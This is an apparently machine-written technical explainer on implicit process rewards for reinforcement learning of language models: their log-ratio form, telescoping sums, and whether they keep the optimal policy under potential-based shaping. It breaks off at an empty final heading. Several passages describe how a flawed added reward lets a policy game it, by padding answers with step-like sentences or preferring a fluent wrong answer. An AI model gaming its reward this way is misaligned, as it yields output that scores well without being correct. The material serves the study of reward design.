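# Implicit process rewards that sum to a sequence-level reward, and whether they preserve the optimal policy

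## Background: step rewards, and when an added reward is harmless

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it write answers, scoring them, and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Usually, a program gives the whole answer one score by checking whether the final result is correct. A *process reward* also scores the intermediate steps, sometimes token by token (a token is a word or word fragment). An *implicit* process reward does this without step labels. It scores each token by the scaled log-ratio of the probabilities that two language models assign to it, and these scores add up to one number for the finished answer.

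Adding such scores to the correctness reward changes the quantity that training maximises, at least formally, and so could change the optimal policy. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a family of added rewards that do not change the optimal policy. Their theorem is still the standard test of whether an added reward is harmless, but one of its conditions is easy to break when the task is writing text.

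### Writing text as a decision process

The theorem is about Markov decision processes, which have states, actions, a rule for which state comes next, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In text generation, the state is the *prefix* (the prompt plus the tokens written so far), the action is the next token, and the transition deterministically appends that token to the prefix. The prompt is $s_0$, and $s_t$ is the prompt followed by the first $t$ tokens of an answer $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$. Token $y_t$ leads from $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t$, and $s_T$ contains the finished answer. The *policy* $\pi_\theta$, the language model in training, picks each token with probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_{t-1})$.

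This process never returns to an earlier state, because the prefix only grows. It also has an enormous number of final states, one for every answer the model could write.

A step can be longer than a token. *SHAPE* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, treats each segment of reasoning as a step, and *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) splits the text at turn boundaries or into chunks of equal length. The algebra below is the same in both cases.

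A verifier scores the finished answer. This score is the *outcome reward* $r_o(y)$, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The verifier can be as simple as a string match against the known solution. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains models that write code to crop and zoom images, and its checker can work this way, giving +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 for no answer.

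### Why anyone wants step rewards, and why they cost so much

An outcome reward is a single number for a response that may be thousands of tokens long. If a forty-line derivation has a mistake in line 38, the 37 correct lines before it get the same 0 as the mistake. Lines of nonsense get a 1 if a lucky guess follows them. Feng and colleagues describe a case where this is a serious problem. Cropping an image can turn a right answer into a wrong one, and the final score doesn't show that the crop was the cause.

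A process reward would fix this, but it is hard to obtain. String comparison is enough to check a final answer, but intermediate steps have no answer key, so checking them requires a judge who can follow an unfinished argument. The number of judgements grows with the number of steps, and the policy's answers change as it trains, so existing labels describe the mistakes of an earlier policy.

Having another model score the steps helps, but Feng and colleagues criticise an earlier system for using GPT-4o this way, because it adds API fees and brings in that model's biases. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, wanted labels only for whole reasoning traces, but their pipeline is still elaborate. It splits each trace into steps, asks a language model which earlier steps each one builds on, and summarises the resulting graph. A judge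 model then compares pairs of traces several times in both orders, and the pipeline keeps only the verdicts that agree. It produced 103,000 training pairs from 64,000 prompts.

Feng and colleagues found a method that uses less compute in their own setting. They make the model answer once before the tool call and once after it, score both answers with the existing checker, and take the difference. This needs two short extra generations and no judge. It works because a tool call divides the answer into a clear before and after, which ordinary reasoning doesn't do.

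### The quantities that training uses

The *return* is the reward still to come from token $t$ onward:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t} r_k$$

With γ = 1 and only an outcome reward, $G_t$ equals $r_o(y)$ at every position, which is the problem described in the previous paragraphs.

The *advantage* measures how much better a token is than the policy's average choice at that prefix:

$$A(s_{t-1}, y_t) = Q(s_{t-1}, y_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

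Here $Q$ is the expected return after writing $y_t$ and then continuing with the policy, and $V$ is the expected return before choosing $y_t$.

The *policy gradient* is the direction in which to change the model's parameters. It raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the rest (written here for γ = 1):

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A(s_{t-1}, y_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_{t-1})\right]$$

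Nobody knows the true advantage, so training estimates it by subtracting a *baseline* $b$ from the observed return:

$$\hat{A}_t = G_t - b(s_{t-1})$$

The baseline reduces noise without changing the expected gradient, as long as it doesn't depend on the current or later tokens. This is because token probabilities always sum to 1, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the possible next tokens is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by a baseline that is the same for all of those tokens.

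A common baseline is the mean reward of a group of $N$ answers sampled for the same prompt. Feng and colleagues use this baseline and also divide by the group's standard deviation. Strictly speaking, the mean breaks the rule because it includes each answer's own reward. But the other $N-1$ answers are independent of that answer, so subtracting the mean multiplies the expected gradient by $1 - 1/N$ without changing its direction. This derivation is not from their paper, and it doesn't cover the division by the standard deviation.

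Finally, most training runs include a *KL penalty*, which charges the policy for drifting away from a fixed *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model from which training started:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r_o(y)\right] - \beta_{\text{KL}}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

With this penalty, the optimal policy balances correctness against staying close to the reference. So the claim that a reward preserves the optimal policy is incomplete unless it specifies the objective.

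Some methods also change the advantage directly. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) leaves the KL penalty unchanged and reshapes the advantage, on correct answers only, so that some tokens count more than others. The 1999 theorem is about added rewards, so it doesn't apply to such changes. Bahrpeyma (2026) likewise writes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the guarantees apply directly only when the task reward is kept and something is added to it.

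### The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell

Added rewards can lead to unintended behavior. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm tried to teach a simulated bicycle rider to reach a goal, and rewarded it for driving towards the goal without penalizing it for driving away. It drove in circles around the starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper of the same name, gives a simpler example on a short track. Each step earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step to the right. One step right and one step back now earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1, and the rider can repeat that forever. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step to the left, the loop earns −2, the same as without the added rewards.

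A language model can't return to an earlier state, since its prefix only grows, but it can pad its answer to collect more reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and a designer adds 0.01 for every sentence that looks like a reasoning step. A wrong answer with 150 such sentences earns 1.5, while a correct answer with 20 earns 1.2.

The repair on the track is the general one. Give every state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and add only the change in potential from one state to the next. For text, the addition at token $t$ is

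$$F_t = \gamma\, \Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})$$

This is *potential-based shaping*. The theorem is that adding it to the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any potential, though a poorly chosen potential may slow learning.

For γ = 1 the proof takes a few lines. Add up the extra rewards over a whole answer:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})\right] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

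Every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the two ends survive. The start $s_0$ is the prompt, which the policy doesn't choose. If the potential is zero at every finished answer, then each answer to that prompt gains the same amount, −Φ($s_0$). Adding one constant to every answer's total cannot change their ranking, so the best policies stay the best. The argument doesn't care whether the objective also contains a KL penalty, because a constant drops out of that comparison too. (That last step is a derivation from the sum above and not part of the 1999 theorem.)

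Ng, Harada and Russell argued from the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of its successors. Klassen shows that subtracting Φ(s) from both sides turns the equation for the original process into the equation for the shaped one. This gives slightly more than the sum does. For any policy, shaping lowers $Q$ and $V$ at a state by the same Φ(s), so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. The exact advantage of every token is also unchanged, so any benefit has to come from better estimates or faster learning. Bahrpeyma says that the preservation results concern safety and do not establish that shaping helps.

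The discount in the shaping term has to be the discount in the return. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) lists this as a condition for potentials defined on histories, which is what prefixes are. Suppose the return has no discount but the shaping term uses some γ below 1. The sum then becomes (again a derivation)

$$\gamma\, \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) - (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \Phi(s_t)$$

When the potentials are positive, the last part is a penalty that grows with every extra step. *SHAPE* deliberately adds such a penalty by tying the discount to the length of each segment. It calls the result a "reasoning tax" and argues that the original objective leaves out the computation used and so does not penalize rambling. Adding the penalty may well be a good idea, but it changes the objective.

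### What the converse does and doesn't rule out

The second half of the theorem, which people tend to overstate, is that potential-based shaping is also *necessary*. An added reward must have the potential form (apart from a positive rescaling of the task reward itself) to preserve the optimal policies for all transitions and task rewards. Any other added reward fails to preserve them in at least one decision process.

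That process may differ from the one being optimized. Text generation has known, deterministic transitions, and a verifier's reward has a known range. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones score 0, adding a bonus that totals between 0 and 0.5 over any answer can't make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one, even if the bonus lacks the potential form. The bonus may still favour some correct answers over others, so the set of optimal policies can shrink even when those policies still give correct answers.

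Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extended the 1999 result by characterising all the reward changes that preserve optimal policies in a given task. Bahrpeyma reviews several wider families, including Generalized Reward Matching, which allows bonuses that depend on the whole history, provided every bonus is subtracted in full before the episode ends. A step reward that lacks the potential form therefore loses the guarantee that it preserves the optimal policy in every task, but it may still be harmless in a particular one. Checking this requires working out the totals it adds to actual answers.

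### The terminal condition

The proof above assumes that the potential is zero at every finished answer. This assumption hardly matters on Klassen's track, because there is only one goal and every rider who finishes collects the same potential. It matters more for text, where each answer is a different ending and can have a different potential.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that shaping can change the optimal policy when final states have different potentials. In his example, one final state gives a reward of 0 and has potential 1,000, while the other gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10. Without discounting, the shaped reward is 1,000 for entering the first state and 110 for entering the second. The first state has the higher shaped reward for any discount factor γ above 10/99.

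In a text version of this example, with invented numbers, the potential measures how polished the text looks so far, and the prompt has a potential of 0.4. The two possible answers are a terse, correct one and a fluent, wrong one.

| Finished answer | Outcome reward | Potential at the end | Total, end potential kept | Total, end potential set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse, correct | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
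| Fluent, wrong | 0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | −0.4 |

If the end potential is kept, the best policy writes the fluent wrong answer. The best policy switches to a worse ending whenever that ending's advantage in potential is larger than its shortfall in outcome reward. If the end potential is set to zero, each answer's total is its outcome reward minus 0.4, and the correct answer again scores 1 higher.

Grześ's *terminal condition* therefore requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode stops. When γ = 1, any common value would also work, since it shifts every answer's total reward equally. When γ < 1, the leftover term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ depends on the answer's length even if the potential doesn't, so zero is the safe choice.

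Skipping the shaping reward on the last transition doesn't solve the problem. Grześ had suggested this in earlier work, but his 2017 paper explains that the sum then ends at $\Phi(s_{T-1})$, so the same problem occurs one step earlier. He also counts any state where a step limit ends the episode as terminal. For a language model, this includes the state where an answer is cut off at the maximum length.

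A learned potential won't meet the condition by itself. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, learn a potential for robot tasks from a model's preferences between images. They hard-code it to zero at terminal states, and everywhere else it is 0.9 times a number between 0 and 1. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so the total reward for the final step is still positive after the potential drops to zero.

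That drop keeps the potential from acting as a second outcome reward, which it would do if its final value stayed in the total and differed between answers. The drop cancels everything a trajectory gained from the potential along the way, even when the potential correctly identifies promising states. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* deliberately keeps the end potential for failed attempts, as partial credit for progress. This is a reasonable choice, but the 1999 theorem no longer guarantees that the optimal policy is preserved, so its justification depends on whether the designer wants partial credit.

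Implicit process rewards also telescope to a single number per answer, but their definition doesn't require that number to be the same for all answers. The first question is therefore whether log-ratio rewards meet the theorem's conditions, especially the terminal condition, and which policy they make optimal if they don't. The second is whether the results for log-ratio rewards from a fixed model still hold while that model is being trained, since the proof assumed a fixed potential. *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends taking the potential from a frozen model because the standard guarantee doesn't directly apply when the potential changes along with the policy. Müller and Kudenko instead keep updating their potential throughout, relying on a later theorem for changing potentials.

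## Computing the token rewards and their sum

The implicit process reward for a token is the scaled log-ratio of the probabilities that the *reward model* $\pi_\phi$ and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ give to it:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid s_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_{t-1})}$$

The reward is positive when the reward model gives the token a higher probability than the reference does, and negative when it gives a lower one. The positive number β sets the scale of the reward and need not equal the $\beta_{\text{KL}}$ of the KL penalty.

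In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed training such a reward model only on labels for whole answers, then computing the step rewards from it. The arithmetic below is the same however the model is trained.

### The procedure

The model card of PRIME-RL's *EurusPRM-Stage2*, a reward model of this type, includes code for the calculation:

1. Join the prompt and the answer, and run each model over the whole text once. The answer already exists, so a single pass gives the probabilities at every position.
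2. At each position, take the log-probability of the token that actually comes next. A model's output at one position predicts the following token, so the labels have to shift by one.
3. Subtract the reference's log-probability from the reward model's and multiply by β.
4. Set the values for the prompt tokens to zero, because the policy didn't write them.
5. Add the values up from left to right.

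The code then prints the running total at the end of each step, so the reward for step 3 is the total at the end of step 3 minus the total at the end of step 2. Yuan and colleagues' printed formula for this difference is wrong because it sums two log-ratios, while the difference contains only one. *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which tests the same kind of reward model on web navigation and text games, gives the correct formula.

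In reinforcement learning, the calculation runs on every batch. PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards) trains a policy on these rewards. At each iteration, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the reward model processes the answers that the policy has just generated.

Running the second model takes extra GPU time. Yuan and colleagues measured how much when a reward model picks the best of several answers. Scoring the answers with both models took about twice as much GPU time as generating them when a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, and 22% as much when a 70-billion-parameter model did. Ordinary process reward models, which need no reference model, took half as much time to score the answers in both cases. With generation included, the second model raised total GPU time by about 50% for the 7-billion-parameter generator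 and 10% for the 70-billion-parameter one.

Both log-probabilities should come from the same software. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, points out that the software that generates text and the software that trains the model give different probabilities even with identical parameters. Even a mismatch of 0.001 per token, if consistent, adds 5 to the log-ratio over 5,000 tokens.

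The token that ends the answer also needs a reward. *From r to Q* (2024) treats a language model as a decision process over tokens, in which an answer finishes only with this end token. If the sum omits the end token's reward, the total is the score of an unfinished prefix.

A quick check is to load the same model in both places, which should make every reward zero. *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a run that starts this way, with both models copied from the same checkpoint. The check reveals differences in numerical precision or input formatting, but not labels shifted by the wrong amount, because that error is the same in both models and cancels.

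### Why the sum telescopes

A language model's probability for a text is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The running total after $t$ tokens, or *prefix score*, is therefore

$$q_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_1, \dots, y_t \mid s_0)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1, \dots, y_t \mid s_0)}$$

with $q_0 = 0$ at the prompt. Each token reward is the difference between two neighbouring prefix scores, $r_t = q_t - q_{t-1}$. Over a complete answer the differences telescope to the *sequence log-ratio*:

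$$r_\phi(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where both probabilities are conditional on the prompt. The differences have the potential form from the 1999 theorem with γ = 1, although the final score $q_T$ varies from answer to answer.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that the prefix score generally grows in magnitude with length. Suppose the reward model's log-probability is higher than the reference model's by an average of 0.1 per token over a 1,000-token answer. The log-ratio is then 100, which gives a total reward of 5 with the β = 0.05 that Yuan and colleagues use, and 0.1 with the 0.001 in PRIME-RL's code. A verifier typically gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, so the choice of β determines whether the sum of the token rewards is much larger or much smaller than the outcome reward. Gao and colleagues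 divide the prefix score by the number of tokens when they train their reward model, but use the undivided score to compute the token rewards.

Yuan and colleagues also consider dropping the reference model to avoid running it. This is equivalent to using a reference that gives every token the same probability, and they argue that the resulting constant cancels when one compares answers. In their tests of picking the best answer, accuracy didn't suffer. But the constant is added once per token, so it cancels exactly only between answers of the same length (this follows from their formula but is not a finding of theirs). With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and β = 0.05, a uniform reference contributes about 0.59 per token. Without that contribution, no token reward can be positive, so an extra token can never raise the total. This is a bigger problem in training than in selection, because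 a policy can learn to write less.

### A two-token example

The vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and every answer is two tokens long. The reference is uniform, so it gives each token a probability of 0.5 and each answer 0.25. The reward model gives A a probability of 0.8 as the first token. For the second token it gives A a probability of 0.9 after A and 0.5 after B. With β = 1, the rewards are:

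| Answer | $\pi_\phi(y)$ | Ratio to reference | First token's reward | Second token's reward | Sum $r_\phi(y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.72 | 2.88 | 0.470 | 0.588 | 1.058 |
| AB | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.470 | −1.609 | −1.139 |
| BA | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.916 | 0 | −0.916 |
| BB | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.916 | 0 | −0.916 |

The first token's reward cannot depend on later tokens, so it is 0.470 for both AA and AB. The example doesn't specify which answers are correct, and the calculation doesn't require that information.

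### The prefix score as a soft maximum

The prefix score uses only tokens that are already in the text. Yuan and colleagues proved, as their Proposition 3.1, that it is nevertheless a kind of average over all the ways the answer could continue:

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)}\left[e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}\right]$$

The average is over complete answers that begin with the prefix $s_t$ and that the reference model finishes. Yuan and colleagues prove this by induction, working backwards from the last token, but there is a shorter way. By definition, $e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}$ is just the ratio $\pi_\phi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Split each probability into the part for the prefix and the part for the continuation $z$:

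$$\sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s_t)\, \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{\le t})\, \pi_\phi(z \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s_t)} = \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})} \sum_z \pi_\phi(z \mid s_t)$$

The reference model's probability of the continuation cancels. The last sum is 1 because the reward model's probabilities over all continuations add up to 1. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β gives $q_t$.

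The derivation requires that every answer eventually ends and that the reference model assigns positive probability to every answer the reward model could generate. Zhang guarantees both by assuming that the vocabulary is finite, that answers have a maximum length, and that the two models assign positive probability to the same set of answers.

In the example, the prefix A has two continuations, with ratios 2.88 and 0.32. Their average is 1.6, so the prefix score in the table is log 1.6 = 0.470.

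Yuan and colleagues go on to call the prefix score an "exact expectation" of the outcome reward, and *MT-RewardTree* (2025), a paper on machine translation, repeats the phrase. This is wrong, or at least very misleading. The plain expectation after the prefix A is (1.058 − 1.139)/2 = −0.041. The first token earns +0.470 even though the average of its two completions is slightly negative. Exponentiating before averaging gives the high-scoring completions more weight, which makes the result a *soft maximum*. (A slip in *EP-GRPO* (2026) could cause further confusion: its version of the formula lacks the 1/β in the exponent and so is correct only for β = 1.)

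The prefix score is still a value in one sense. Zhang proves that this log-average equals the maximum, over all policies, of the expected reward minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference. After the prefix A, the best policy is the reward model itself, which writes A with probability 0.9. Its average reward is 0.838 and its KL penalty is 0.368, which leaves 0.470. So the score is the value of an optimal continuation under a KL penalty, not the average reward the current policy or the reference would get.

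### How far the soft maximum is from the average

Proposition 3.2 of Yuan and colleagues puts the prefix score between the plain average and the maximum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)}[r_\phi(y)] \;\le\; q_t \;\le\; \max_{y \text{ extending } s_t} r_\phi(y)$$

The left inequality is Jensen's (the log of an average is at least the average of the logs), and the right one holds because no average can exceed the largest value. The soft maximum approaches the plain average as β goes to infinity and the maximum as β goes to 0.

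The limits are easiest to see with a simpler reward. Put the verifier's 0-or-1 reward into the formula in place of $r_\phi$. The soft maximum then depends only on how often the reference succeeds from the prefix. The table gives values calculated from the formula:

| Reference's success rate from the prefix | Plain average | Soft maximum, β = 1 | Soft maximum, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
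| 50% | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With β = 0.05, the soft maximum mostly reflects whether success is still possible. A prefix with a 1% chance of success still scores 0.77. A mistake that cuts the chance from 90% to 1% lowers the plain average by 0.89 but the soft maximum by only about 0.22.

Yuan and colleagues present the bounds as an advantage over methods that label a step by sampling continuations from it. Some of those methods mark the step as good if any continuation succeeds, which they say overestimates its value. Others use the fraction that succeeds, which they say underestimates it when the sampling model is weak. A score between these two estimates could avoid both errors, but it isn't necessarily accurate. In the 1% row of the table, the score is much closer to the first estimate than to the second.

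The limits hold the reward fixed while β changes, but $r_\phi$ itself contains β as a factor. For two given models, doubling β doubles the average, the prefix score and the maximum, so the score stays in the same relative position between its bounds. (This follows from the definitions, but Yuan and colleagues don't discuss it.) Changing β after training therefore only rescales the rewards. Moving the score towards the average or the maximum requires training a different reward model.

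### What the identity leaves open

Proposition 3.1 holds for any two language models that meet the conditions on their probabilities, even if neither was trained on the task. If the reward model were trained on recipes and the reference model on legal contracts, the prefix score would still be the soft maximum of the learned reward $r_\phi$ over the completions, but $r_\phi$ would have nothing to do with whether an answer is correct. The link between $r_\phi$ and the verifier's reward $r_o$ has to come from training.

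Training doesn't fully determine the token rewards either. Gao and colleagues argue that many ways of spreading reward over the tokens give the same total, so fitting the totals leaves the individual token rewards poorly determined. By the algebra above, the totals for all possible answers fix $\pi_\phi$ exactly, and with it every token reward, but training uses only a tiny sample of those answers. In the example, the total of 1.058 for AA would be the same if the two token rewards were swapped, and only the totals for other answers rule that out.

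### The normalisation constraint

At the prompt the prefix score is zero, since no tokens have earned anything yet. Proposition 3.1 then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}\right] = 1$$

for every prompt. In the example, (2.88 + 0.32 + 0.40 + 0.40)/4 = 1. The constraint comes from the reward model's probabilities adding up to 1, so a higher score for one answer has to come at the expense of others.

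This limits how much correct answers can earn. The following bound is a derivation from the constraint and doesn't appear in the paper by Yuan and colleagues. Let $p$ be the reference's success rate on a prompt. Correct answers contribute $p$ times their average of $e^{r_\phi/\beta}$, which can't exceed the total of 1. Jensen's inequality then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[r_\phi(y) \mid y \text{ correct}\right] \le \beta \log \frac{1}{p}$$

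With $\beta = 0.05$ and $p = 0.5$, the bound is about 0.035. It rises to 0.115 when the reference succeeds 10% of the time and falls to 0.005 when it succeeds 90% of the time. A verifier would give each correct answer a reward of 1. The bound applies only to the average over answers sampled from the reference. A single answer can exceed it, as can the average for a policy that has moved away from the reference.

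It follows that $r_\phi$ can never simply equal the verifier's 0-or-1 reward on a prompt that the reference sometimes solves. The closest it can come is that reward minus a constant for the prompt. *2D-DPO* (2024), a method for training on preferences, has the same constant in its algebra: the total reward of an answer is the value of the prompt plus the sum of the log-ratios, where the log-ratios belong to the optimal policy. Zhang gives the constant as

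$$c = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r_o(y)/\beta}\right]$$

With β = 0.05 and $p$ = 0.5, $c$ is about 0.965. A perfectly fitted reward model would then give correct answers 0.035 and wrong ones −0.965. The gap is still 1, as it should be, but almost all of it is below zero. The sign and size of $r_\phi$ are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the prompt is. A score of 0.03 is nearly the most an average correct answer can earn on the 50% prompt, but only about a quarter of the most one can earn on the 10% prompt.

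The constraint also makes high scores rare among the reference's answers. The share of answers with a ratio of at least $k$ can't exceed $1/k$, since otherwise the average ratio would be above 1. At β = 0.05, a score of 0.5 requires a ratio of about 22,000, so at most about one in 22,000 of the reference's answers can reach it.

Zhang notes that the same normalisation applies to the next token at every prefix. The reward model's probability for a token can't exceed 1, so the token's reward can't exceed β log(1/$\pi_{\text{ref}}$(token)). A token with a high reference probability can get a large negative reward but only a tiny positive one. For example, if the reference gives a token a probability of 0.99 and β = 0.05, the reward is at most 0.0005, but it is −0.23 if the reward model cuts that probability to 0.01.

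The token-level constraint can be used to detect shifted labels, which the same-model check misses (this is also a derivation). To run the test, one samples text from the reference model at temperature 1, without excluding any tokens, and averages $e^{r_t/\beta}$ over the sampled tokens. If the code is right, the average should be close to 1. The same test on whole answers works in theory but rarely in practice, because the average depends on a few answers with enormous ratios, which a sample of ordinary size will almost certainly miss.

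## Testing whether the reward keeps the optimal policy

*From r to Q* correctly argues that implicit process rewards preserve the optimal policy when the log-ratio replaces the task reward. This holds even though the sum of the rewards differs from answer to answer, which suggests that they fail the terminal condition. If a training run instead adds the log-ratio to a verifier's score, the rewards may not preserve the optimal policy.

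### The log-ratio as a shaped reward

Suppose each token has a task reward $r(s_{t-1}, y_t)$, which may be zero for all tokens except the last, and training includes a KL penalty of weight β. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest achievable expected future reward minus future penalty from prefix $s$. $V^*$ is zero at a finished answer because no rewards or penalties remain.

The derivation starts from a standard result about KL-penalised problems. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is a softmax over the optimal action values:

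$$\pi^*(y_t \mid s_{t-1}) = \exp\left(\frac{Q^*(s_{t-1}, y_t) - V^*(s_{t-1})}{\beta}\right)$$

The Bellman equation relates those action values to the reward:

$$Q^*(s_{t-1}, y_t) = r(s_{t-1}, y_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_{t-1}) + V^*(s_t)$$

The middle term is the part of the KL penalty that involves the reference model. Substituting the second equation into the first, taking logarithms and moving the reference term to the left gives

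$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_{t-1})} = r(s_{t-1}, y_t) + V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-1})$$

So the log-ratio is the task reward plus potential-based shaping, with $V^*$ as the potential and γ = 1. The terminal condition also holds, because $V^*$ is zero at every finished answer. The log-ratios over a whole answer add up to the total task reward minus $V^*(s_0)$, and $V^*(s_0)$ is the same for every answer to the prompt.

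Definition 1 of *From r to Q* calls two token rewards equivalent if they differ by Φ($s_t$) − Φ($s_{t-1}$) for some potential Φ, and the paper cites the 1999 theorem to conclude that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy. Its Theorem 1 extends this to preference data, where people choose the better of two answers. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two answers' total rewards, so the constant $V^*(s_0)$ cancels. By Theorem 1, every class of equivalent rewards consistent with this model has a member of the log-ratio form, provided $V^*$ is zero at all finished answers. This explains how Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on such choices, can learn token rewards from labels on whole answers.

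The two-token example can illustrate this, with AB as the only correct answer and β = 1. A model that is exactly optimal for that reward gives these log-ratios (calculated from the formula above):

| Answer | Outcome reward | First token | Second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | 0.263 | 0.380 | 0.643 |
| AA | 0 | 0.263 | −0.620 | −0.357 |
| BA or BB | 0 | −0.357 | 0 | −0.357 |

Each sum is the outcome reward minus 0.357, so replacing the outcome reward with these token rewards does not change which answers are best, with or without a KL penalty.

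### What the argument assumes

The first assumption is that the reward model is exactly $\pi^*$, the optimal policy for the task reward under a KL penalty with the same β and reference. The previous section's reward model gives AA a probability of 0.72, so it is far from $\pi^*$ if AB is the correct answer.

*From r to Q* points out that every language model is optimal for some reward. For an arbitrary reward model $\pi_\phi$, that reward is $r_\phi$ or any reward equivalent to it. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the token rewards preserve the optimum of $r_\phi$. This is useful only if $r_\phi$ agrees with the verifier. According to the paper, the training data determines how close the learned rewards are to the true ones.

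One of its experiments suggests they may not be very close. The experiment used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, then used beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at once, to find summaries with a high probability under the trained model. If the model is exactly optimal, this is the same as searching for the highest reward, including the reference term. With five beams, the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries, as judged by GPT-4, rose by 10–15% compared with one beam. With more beams, the win rate fell and the summaries became much longer. The paper interprets the growing length as a sign of over-optimising the reward. The test used only 256 prompts, but it shows what can happen when an optimiser searches hard for high log-ratios.

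The other assumption is that the log-ratio *replaces* the task reward. The derivation has $r$ on the right-hand side, so the log-ratio already contains it. Adding the log-ratio to $r$ counts the task reward twice if the reward model is exact, and mixes two different objectives if it isn't. *2D-DPO* repeats the equivalence and calls the log-ratio the optimal advantage function. This is the advantage for $\pi^*$, which can be quite different from the advantage for the policy in training.

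### Why telescoping alone proves nothing

A training run may keep the verifier's reward and add the token rewards to it. This may not preserve the optimal policy, even though each token reward is a difference between two prefix scores, $r_t = q_t - q_{t-1}$, and so resembles potential-based shaping.

That argument would show that every token reward preserves the optimal policy, however bad the reward is. In text generation, a prefix contains its whole history, so there is exactly one way to reach it. We can therefore take any token reward and define the potential of a prefix as the sum of the rewards so far, which makes every reward a difference of potentials. For the bonus of 0.01 for every sentence that looks like a reasoning step, the potential is 0.01 times the number of such sentences. This bonus telescopes, but it still lets a long wrong answer score higher than a short correct one.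 The same construction fails on the short track from the first section, because the rider can reach the same square by routes that earn different amounts.

Definition 1 of *From r to Q*, taken literally, therefore makes any two token rewards equivalent. Theorem 1 avoids this by requiring $V^*$ to be zero at finished answers. Grześ noticed a similar gap in the 1999 paper, which discussed the shaping rewards in goal states but not the potentials of those states.

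A discount doesn't help either. For γ below 1, any token reward on a tree still has a potential that reproduces it, and the term left over at the end is the discounted sum of the token rewards.

So everything depends on the terminal condition. Here the potential is the prefix score, which is zero at the prompt and $r_\phi(y)$ at the end, so the total reward for an answer is

$$r_o(y) + r_\phi(y)$$

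The second term varies with the answer, so it can change the optimal policy. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes the same problem with exploration bonuses.

### The verdict in the two-token example

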